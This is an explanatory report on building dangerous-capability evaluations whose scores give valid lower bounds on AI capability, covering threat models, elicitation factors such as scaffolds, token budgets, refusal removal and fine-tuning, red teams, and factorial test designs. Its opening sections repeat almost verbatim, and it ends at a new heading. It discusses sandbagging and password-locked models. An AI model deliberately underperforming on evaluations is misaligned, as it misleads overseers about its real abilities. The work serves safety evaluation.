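# Setting an evaluation specification that gives a valid lower bound on a dangerous AI capability

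## What it means to bound a capability from below

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and counts how many it completes. In a hacking test, the model might get a command line on an isolated machine and have to retrieve a secret string from a second machine that has a security flaw. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine categories of dangerous capability, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. It distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to do harm. A capability evaluation covers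 only what the model could do if someone, or the model itself, tried.

Developers and governments base decisions on evaluation results. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to inform a developer's decisions about whether to start or pause a training run, on what terms to release a model, and how strongly to secure it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical.

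OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework, so the 2025 wording may not last. In the European Union, developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to compare the risks they find with defined risk tiers, including safety margins, before continuing development or deployment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

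If the score behind such a decision is too low, a developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If it is too high, the developer may hold back a harmless model for months, and people outside the company will have less reason to believe the next warning.

### What a specification contains

A score depends on both the model and the specification, which is everything the evaluator fixes about the test. The specification includes the prompt, the tools the model may use, the compute budget, the number of attempts per task, any extra training, and the rule for scoring an attempt. It also includes the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it take many steps, use tools and manage its context.

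Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes some common techniques. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They give it a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another. An elicitation factor is any element of the specification that can change the score.

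Two evaluators can test the same model on the same tasks, report different success rates, and both be right, because one allowed ten attempts and the other allowed one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, argues that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability is only a claim about a testing configuration.

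## What it means to bound a capability from below

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The evaluator gives the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and counts how many it completes. In a hacking test, for instance, the model might get a command line on an isolated machine and have to retrieve a secret string from a second machine that has a security flaw. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists nine families of dangerous capability, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. It distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to do harm. A capability evaluation concerns only what the model could do if someone,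 or the model itself, set out to do it.

Developers and governments use evaluation results to make decisions. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to inform whether to start or pause a training run, on what terms to release a model, and how strongly to secure it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical.

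OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting its safety framework, so the 2025 wording may not last. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to compare the risks they find with defined risk tiers, including safety margins, before they proceed with development or deployment.

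If an evaluation understates a model's capability, the developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If the score is too high, the developer may hold back a harmless model for months, and people outside the company will have less reason to believe the next warning.

### What a specification contains

A score describes how a model performs under a particular specification, which is everything the evaluator fixes about the test. The specification includes the prompt, the tools the model may use, the compute budget, the number of attempts per task, any extra training, and the rule for scoring an attempt. It also includes the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it take many steps, use tools and manage its context.

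Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes some common techniques. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They may also give it a command line or internet access, keep the best of several answers, or have several copies of it criticise one another. An elicitation factor is any single element of the specification that can change the score.

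Two evaluators can test the same model on the same tasks and correctly report different success rates if one allows ten attempts and the other allows one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### True success rate and reachable capability

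The true success rate of specification s, written p(s), is the share of tasks the model would complete under s if the evaluator could run it on the whole population of tasks that the test represents. Evaluators can't observe p(s) directly, so they estimate it from a sample, such as a run on 100 tasks.

An actor who wants to misuse the model has no reason to keep to the evaluator's choice of s. Let S be the set of all specifications open to that actor. The reachable capability, R, is the highest true success rate in the set:

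R = the maximum of p(s) over all s in S

R is the maximum of p(s) over all s in S, so p(s) is a lower bound on R for any s in S, even a clumsy one. If an evaluator tried one plain prompt and knew that its p(s) was 0.10, they would know that R is at least 0.10.

In practice, the evaluator estimates p(s) and uses the estimate to compute a lower confidence bound, L. The method is chosen so that, over repeated uses, L is at or below the true value in at least a stated share of cases, here 95%. Since p(s) ≤ R, L is also at or below R whenever L ≤ p(s). A valid bound on the tested specification is therefore a valid bound on reachable capability, at the same confidence, with no further argument about elicitation. If elicitation is poor, L will be far below R and may be useless, though still valid.

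The argument has one condition, that s must belong to S. If the evaluator used something the actor could not, p(s) may be higher than R, so it can't be relied on as a lower bound.

### The actor decides which specifications count

What belongs in S depends on the threat model, a description of who might do the harm and by what means. The evaluator has to specify this before anyone can say what a score bounds. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their computing resources. Money matters mostly because it buys more computing, which allows longer runs and more attempts.

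Access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, drastically changes what an adversary can do. Someone who holds the weights can train the model further on the dangerous task, while someone who reaches it only through a company's service must work with the version on offer, including its refusals. Under its framework, OpenAI aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, so it tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The framework lists fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) as a step to add if the company plans to release the weights.

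If one actor can do everything a second actor can, and more, the first actor's set contains the second's, so the first actor's R is at least as high. A lower bound from a simple, inexpensive specification therefore carries over to every better-equipped actor, but a bound from a more demanding specification does not carry over to less-equipped ones. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on thousands of hacking transcripts and then measures a 60% success rate has learned something about what people who hold the weights can do, but perhaps nothing about what a customer who has only a chat window can do.

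Regulators and outside reviewers have begun to ask for this match between tester and actor. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU Code as requiring signatories to use elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they justify such a match. One framework earned half marks on this criterion because it listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but gave no empirical evidence that these were comprehensive enough and did not link them to what threat actors would do.

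The set also grows with time, because people keep inventing better scaffolds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that an outsider with a better scaffold or more compute can surpass the results of developers' own tests. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, to be reassessed as techniques improve. R is therefore well defined only if it specifies a date and an actor.

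### What goes into an observed score

Evaluators usually try several specifications and report the one that scored best. Four quantities then make up the reported figure:

observed score = reachable capability − elicitation gap − shortfall + sampling error

The elicitation gap is R minus the true success rate of the best specification tested. The shortfall is the true rate of that best specification minus the true rate of the one the evaluator chose, and it arises when the evaluator chooses a worse one. Sampling error is the difference between the chosen specification's score on these tasks and its true rate. The equation is an identity, so it holds in every evaluation, but the sizes of the terms vary and the evaluator sees only their total.

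An invented example makes this concrete. An evaluator has n = 100 hacking tasks and K = 20 candidate specifications, and runs every candidate on every task. The best score is 43 out of 100. Unknown to the evaluator, the best of the 20 candidates has a true success rate of 0.30, while the actor in the threat model could reach 0.50 with a scaffold that the evaluator never tried. The elicitation gap is 0.20. If the top-scoring candidate really is the best one, the shortfall is zero and the sum runs:

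0.50 − 0.20 − 0 + 0.13 = 0.43

The winner might also be a weaker candidate that had more luck. With a true rate of 0.26, it would give:

0.50 − 0.20 − 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.43

The 0.43 figure is higher than the true score of anything the evaluator tested, but lower than what the actor could reach. Picking the highest of 20 noisy scores favours candidates that got lucky, and this selection bias made the figure too high. The bias here is 0.13, which is more than 20 candidates on 100 tasks would normally produce.

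An evaluator who reports "at least 0.43" in this example makes a true statement about the actor, but only because the elicitation gap happens to be larger than the overstatement from sampling error. The evaluator can't rely on the two errors to offset each other, because sampling error depends on the number of tasks and candidates, while the gap depends on what the actor can do that the evaluator did not. If the evaluator finds a much better scaffold, the best tested specification might have a true rate of 0.48. With the same 0.13 of luck, the score would be 0.61, which is a false lower bound because the actor can reach only 0.50.

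An evaluator can reduce the sampling error by adding tasks, and can use statistical methods to account for what remains. But no amount of data on the 20 candidate specifications will reveal the elicitation gap, because that gap concerns specifications outside the 20.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People say "the model has this capability" to make claims of quite different strength. The weakest is that the model can do the task at least once. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a single genuine success proves this claim. The proof needs no statistics, and the success still counts if the evaluator tried 20 specifications before finding it. The evaluator does have to rule out a false success, in which a run passes although the model did not do what the task was meant to measure.

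One success can matter a lot to an actor who can retry. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). But the actor must be able to recognise the success, which is easy when the task is to open a locked system and much harder when it is to design a pathogen.

The second claim is that the model succeeds at least this often. To support it, the evaluator needs a defined population of tasks and a lower confidence bound that allows for having picked the best of several candidates. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standardised cybersecurity test. The evaluator can predict a similar rate on further questions of the same kind, but real attacks do not come from a standardised set, so the success rate on them may be higher or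 lower.

The third claim is "the model cannot do this" or, in a milder form, "no actor of this kind can get it to succeed more often than this". It covers every specification in S, including those the evaluator never ran, so 20 failures out of 20 specifications do not establish it, even with a tight confidence interval around each one. In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI admitted that it could not make this claim. It said that it could not rule out the capability, which is weaker than saying that the model has it, and it made the stronger statement only after gathering more evidence.

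### A red team in the actor's place

To support a "cannot", the evaluator has to argue that the elicitation gap is zero or close to it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer, Redwood Research, 2025) describes how such an argument might go. The developer employs a red team to stand in for the untrusted humans and attack or misuse the model as they would. If the red team is at least as capable as those people, it should already have got out of the model whatever they could. In the notation above, the best tested p(s) is at least R. An upper confidence limit on the red team's success rate would then also limit the actor's.

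Clymer thinks comparing a red team with human adversaries is fairly straightforward, so long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed. The comparison depends on labour and skill. In his example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all lone-wolf terrorists combined, and its members are probably more skilled. The team would not outmatch the whole open-source community, but it can read whatever that community publishes, as the terrorists can, so it does not fall behind the terrorists. When techniques improve, the developer runs the evaluation again. This works only if the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can still react to a worse result.

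The argument requires the red team to find a specification at least as good as the actor's best, and headcount is only a proxy for that. A few people with rare expertise might find a scaffold that a hundred contractors missed. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators who outperform attackers can assess the risk of misuse, but they doubt that any evaluators meet this condition. They consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or under-elicit the model. They think evaluators may well outperform amateurs, but states have their own specialists, and the information needed to judge how good those specialists are is classified. If the weights leak, attackers are in roughly the same position as the evaluators.

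A human red team also cannot stand in for the model. If the concern is an AI system acting on its own, the system might use abilities that no human tester brought out, or it might have deliberately underperformed on the evaluation (sandbagging). Clymer treats this as a separate and harder problem, with its own arguments about whether training removes the underperformance.

Clymer defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper ones, a view that Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls a commonplace by now. Barnett and Thiergart are talking about what follows from observed behaviour, and observed success can only show that the score is at least that high. Clymer's definition covers the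 whole procedure, in which the developer chooses a measure of risk, builds tasks that resemble it, elicits performance, and extrapolates to the deployment. This procedure gives an upper bound only on the premise that the red team matches the adversary, and without that premise it gives a lower bound. The real disagreement is over how often a developer can justify the premise. Clymer's position is stronger for lone amateurs facing a well-guarded model, while Barnett and Thiergart's is stronger for states, or for weights already in circulation.

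The two bounds also require different specifications. For a lower bound, the specification must stay within the actor's means. For an upper bound, the red team must use all of those means or more, and Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as models without safety training and the ability to fine-tune. A score obtained with those advantages may support the claim that the actor will do no better, but it cannot, without further evidence, support the claim that the actor could do as well.

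## Choosing which elicitation factors to test

Poor elicitation can leave a valid lower bound far too low to be useful. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models' performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Evaluators can't try every combination of prompts, tools and budgets, so they need to know which factors tend to affect the score and which ones the actor could use.

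| Factor | How it can raise the score | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Gets the model to plan, split up the task or check its work | Anyone, including someone with only a chat window |
| Tools | Let the model run code, search the web and see the results of its actions | Chat users have the tools the company supplies; customers with programming access can add their own |
| Scaffold | Keeps track of progress over many steps and helps the model recover from errors | Anyone with programming access, since many scaffolds are public |
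| Token budget | Lets the model work long enough to finish | Anyone who can pay |
| Attempts | Give the model more chances to succeed | Actors who can recognise a success and afford the failures |
| Removal of refusals | Stops the model from declining dangerous tasks | Holders of the weights; others need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusals |
| Fine-tuning | Improves the model at the dangerous task or at similar ones | Mainly holders of the weights |

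### Token budget

The token budget caps how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) the model may read and write in one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model used the same simple scaffold and ran each task ten times. The model was told whether each answer it submitted was correct in five of those runs, but not in the other five. The caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. When a run grew too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with a summary, a technique called compaction.

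The researchers compared scores at these caps with scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added an average of 11.9 points. Gains on both benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. HealthBench, which grades answers to medical queries, gained 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, gained 0.3 points between 16 million and 30 million.

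How much a bigger token budget adds depends heavily on the previous cap. Evaluators already allow a lot of tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so the figure for that benchmark doesn't show that tokens are unimportant for programming. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this work, reports a gain of about 25% on two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

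The cyber results matter most for dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks (hacking tests with a secret string to retrieve), and all ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project by AISI and the AI security company Irregular, found that models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also built a simulated attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

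AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take on the task, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the best models can complete narrow cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability on 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours on 50 million. Both figures could support a valid lower bound, but the 2-hour figure is far too low for an actor who can afford the larger budget. Most actors can afford it, since AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million cap and less than $60 for the most expensive.

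Newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a cap that was generous for last year's model may be too tight for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues check whether a score is still rising with this formula:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they count anything below 1 as weak growth. If a hypothetical model scored 43% at the cap and 40% at half the cap, growth would be about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the evaluator should raise the cap. A flat curve is weaker evidence, because more tokens might still help under a different scaffold.

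### Scaffold, tools and prompt

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and limited the model to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the model solved around 33% of the tasks. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%.

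An evaluator who used only the simple scaffold would have reported about half the performance people were already getting from the model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. The highest-scoring systems typically have more tools or compute, and many have prompts written for the benchmark, with separate instructions for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. The 62.2% is also the top score on a public leaderboard, so some of it may be luck.

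On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a much smaller difference between simple and strong elicitation, 55% against 66% by January 2026. They think this is probably because people had put far less effort into elicitation on Cybench. A small known effect is therefore a weak reason to leave out a factor when testing a dangerous capability, since few people may have tried to make the effect larger.

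*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing and file reading. Starace, an independent researcher, registered his predictions in advance and tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was a basic loop of reasoning and acting, the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before it started.

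The largest difference between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, which mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The basic loop also had a different web-browsing tool, so not all of the difference comes from the scaffold's structure. For GPT-5.5, the difference on the harder questions was 6 points.

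On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from its scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on scaffolding. The best scaffold also varied by model. The three-role design beat the basic loop for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini did best with the plan written in advance. An evaluator who reuses the scaffold that worked best for another model may therefore limit the performance of the model under test.

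Some scaffold choices are easy to overlook because they look like technical defaults. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games played without instructions. Its official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and discarded the oldest messages when the history grew too long. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of discarding old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's owners later found a large effect from similar settings on another OpenAI model. Any paying customer can switch these settings on, so they belong in the specification for almost every actor.

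Prompts are the easiest factor to change, but their effects are the least predictable. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a test by Lin and colleagues that measured the effect of each component separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 points to the score, tools added 3.3, and middleware (software that sits between the model and its tools) added 2.2. The new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points. A prompt that reads well to the evaluator may not improve the model's performance, and may even reduce it.

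An actor doesn't have to design any of this by hand. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with 8 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip and no outside help. The attacker could allow more attempts or longer runs, have the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, have it redesign its own workflow, or fine-tune it on its own successful solutions. Success on a set of high-school hacking problems rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The test set had only 36 tasks and the model was a fairly small open one, so the figure won't transfer to current models. But the result shows that weak actors can improve a specification with little compute when they can tell from the task whether they have succeeded.

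### Refusals and fine-tuning

A model that refuses a task scores zero, even if it is able to do the task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe testing gpt-oss before the company published its weights. The ordinary version scored 0.0 on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained it further with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They also trained it on biology problems with a web browser. After all this training, the model scored above human experts on the same questions.

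Part of that gain came from the model no longer refusing, and part from its improved ability in biology. Even after the training, the model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and on most of the biology tests it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its own High threshold.

The two kinds of training suit different actors. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. Few amateurs have all of these, but an amateur can download an "uncensored" version of many open models. For a model with public weights, nearly every actor's specification should therefore include removal of refusals, but only a well-funded actor's should include heavy fine-tuning.

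It is hard to judge how well any elicitation method works, because nobody knows the true ceiling of an ordinary model's abilities. *The Elicitation Game* addresses this by using models built to have a known ability that a password unlocks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how to make two kinds of such models. The simpler kind learns from examples to answer correctly when the password is present and wrongly when it is absent. The tougher kind is also trained with circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal processing as well as its answers when the password is absent.

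The evaluators must recover the ability without the password. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting did so for both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the tougher model's hidden ability. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would therefore have measured that model's multiple-choice ability correctly but badly underestimated its coding ability. Combinations of techniques also seemed to do better than single ones.

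*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked capabilities, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow range of problems. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, often worked too, but it was less reliable. These results may be optimistic because, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes, a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning.

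Fine-tuning may teach the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. This doesn't matter for a lower bound on what an actor can achieve, as long as the actor could do the same training, but it does matter for a claim about the model as released.

### Repeated attempts

The 40% chance of a success in ten attempts at a 5% success rate comes from a general formula. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

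1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 20, this comes to 64%.

The p in the formula is the chance of solving a single task in one attempt, and using an average over many tasks instead is a mistake. Suppose the model has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but 20 attempts per task would solve only about 44% of the tasks, because extra attempts don't help with the impossible half. An evaluator who put the 5% average into the formula would report 64%, which is too high to be a lower bound.

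Wei and colleagues avoid this by working out the chance for each task separately and then averaging. If the model makes k₀ runs at a task and c of them succeed, the estimated chance that k attempts include a success is:

1 − C(k₀ − c, k) / C(k₀, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, one success in 12 runs gives an estimated 42% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

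The k-attempt figure is a lower bound on what the actor can achieve only if the actor can recognise a success. Someone who must pick at random from 20 candidate pathogen designs, one of them correct, has a 5% chance of picking the right one.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers within a run and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when it did not. Achieving even the 9.3-point gain in practice would require someone to pick out the correct answer afterwards. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Another model could sometimes choose the best answer and recover much of the loss, though the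 researchers tried this only in a small pilot.

An actor who can't recognize the correct answer could use voting instead, which means running several copies of the model and taking the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this on two biology tests and saw no improvement.

The actor must also be able to keep trying after a failure. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets on which earlier attempts have lasting effects. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a network may block the attacker's address. Against such a target, k may be 1, and the evaluator should report the single-attempt rate.

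Money is less of an obstacle in cyber tasks. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, that is $200. In biology, each failure may also use up materials and weeks of laboratory time, and may attract attention.

On a fixed budget, making more attempts also means making each run shorter. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. The ten short runs raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and some of the newest models did worse with short runs. An actor with a fixed sum for a long hacking task may do better to spend it all on one run.

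### Factors that work only together

Changing one factor at a time from a baseline can miss factors that help much more in combination. Suppose a model scores 10% at baseline, 12% with tools, 12% with a larger token budget, and 35% with both. An evaluator who tested each change separately would see two gains of 2 points, might expect about 14% from the pair or drop both as not worth the trouble, and would miss the 35% score. The combination helps more because the model needs tools to test its ideas and enough tokens to run more than a few commands.

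Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size here is the score with both changes, minus the two scores with one change each, plus the baseline:

35 − 12 − 12 + 10 = 21 points

Real evaluations show the same pattern. *CTIFoundry* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyses information about cyber threats. Its developers added purpose-built tools and task-specific instructions to a plain scaffold, and tested all four combinations. On one of nine types of task, the agent scored 0.317 with neither addition, 0.350 with the instructions, 0.600 with the tools and 1.000 with both. Adding the separate gains would give only about 0.63. On another type of task, adding the instructions to the tools lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.723. Across all nine types, the score with both was 0.829, close to the 0.808 expected from the separate gains,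 so an overall score can hide a strong interaction on the tasks that matter most.

A factor can also stop mattering once another is in place. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Each level was run with the standard scaffold and with one that preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the other scaffold, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, which left almost no room for effort to make a difference. The standard scaffold also gave a higher score with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort, so an evaluator who tried only those two levels with this scaffold would have concluded that reasoning made the model worse.

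#### Full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors, so only sampling error can make it miss an interaction between them. The drawback is that m on/off factors need 2^m specifications. Two factors need four, and seven need 128, which on 100 tasks means 12,800 runs.

A fractional factorial design uses a balanced subset of the combinations. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case also wants to test a reworded prompt, which in truth has no effect. A full design for three factors has eight specifications. One standard half keeps the four with an odd number of factors switched on:

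| Specification | Score |
|---|---|
| Tools only | 12% |
| Larger budget only | 12% |
| New prompt only | 10% |
| All three | 35% |

The evaluator estimates the prompt's effect by subtracting the average score without it, 12%, from the average score with it, 22.5%. The prompt appears to add 10.5 points although it does nothing, because with only four specifications the evaluator can't separate its effect from the interaction between tools and budget.

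This confusion matters less for a lower bound than in most experiments. The evaluator wants a specification that scores highly, and the one with all three factors on scores 35% regardless of which factors raised the score. The confusion is harmful if the evaluator uses the estimated effects to decide which factors to discard.

With more factors, a half design is much safer. There are also fewer factors to test than it seems, because token budget and number of attempts don't need their own specifications. If the evaluator records when each run first succeeds, one set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget, provided the scaffold doesn't tell the model how many tokens are left. Repeated runs also give the score for any smaller number of attempts. If the model refuses dangerous tasks, the evaluator can remove refusals in every run.

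That leaves five factors to vary: prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning effort and fine-tuning. Testing every combination would take 32 specifications. If interactions among three or more factors are small, the evaluator can test only the 16 combinations with an odd number of factors turned on and still estimate each factor's effect and each two-factor interaction separately. The evaluator with 20 candidate specifications and 100 tasks could run these 16, the plain baseline, and three that an expert built by hand. At about $10 a run, AISI's average for cyber tasks at the 50-million cap, the 2,000 runs would cost around $20,000. If the actor can't fine-tune, only four factors remain, and all 16 combinations fit into the same plan.

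On–off designs are still crude, because "scaffold on" tests only one particular scaffold, and the actor may have a better one. These designs help the evaluator combine existing ideas but don't produce new ones, and the more configurations the evaluator tests, the more chance inflates the best score.

### Which factors to include

The evaluator can settle the list in this order:

1. Leave out every factor that the actor could not use.
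2. Fix the factors whose best setting is clear. This means the largest token budget the actor could pay for, and no refusals if the actor could get rid of them. Allow k attempts only if the actor could recognise a success and afford k − 1 failures.
3. Vary the remaining factors in combination, starting with those that have had the largest effects on similar tasks. Scaffold and tools will usually come first. Fine-tuning joins them for anyone who holds the weights.
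4. If nobody has measured a factor on similar tasks, treat its effect as possibly large.
5. Drop a factor only after switching it off in the strongest specifications, and never because it did little on its own.

How large a factor's effect must be to make it worth testing depends on the decision. If the lower bound is 20% and the developer would act at 50%, the evaluator needs to test a scaffold change that has added 28 points, but can put off a prompt change that has never added more than 3. If the bound is already above 50%, the evaluator can stop, since better elicitation would only raise it.

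The fifth step needs care when two factors can substitute for each other. When ARC Prize turned down the reasoning effort, Astra's score barely fell with the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, but it fell 45 points from maximum to low effort with the standard scaffold. An evaluator should therefore remove one factor at a time and retest after each removal.

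## Checking that recorded failures and successes are real

Before comparing specifications by score, an evaluator has to check that the recorded passes and failures are genuine. A grader, usually a program, marks each run as a pass or a fail, and either mark can be wrong. A run may fail because the software crashed, or pass because the model found the answer in a file it was not meant to open. If such errors affect one specification more than another, the evaluator may choose the worse one. In Starace's comparison of scaffolds, counting runs spoiled by a software fault as failures halved the largest difference.

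To find out why a run passed or failed, someone has to read its transcript, the record of what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, recommends in an example protocol that someone read every run that scored below the maximum, to rule out faults in the task, the scoring, the infrastructure and the scaffold. An evaluator who wants a lower bound should read the passes too, because the bound depends on them and checking only the failures can raise the score but never lower it.

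In the invented case, 20 specifications on 100 tasks produce 2,000 transcripts, which would take about 333 hours to read at ten minutes each. The evaluator could save most of that time by reading every pass from the leading specifications and a random sample of failures from all 20.

### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

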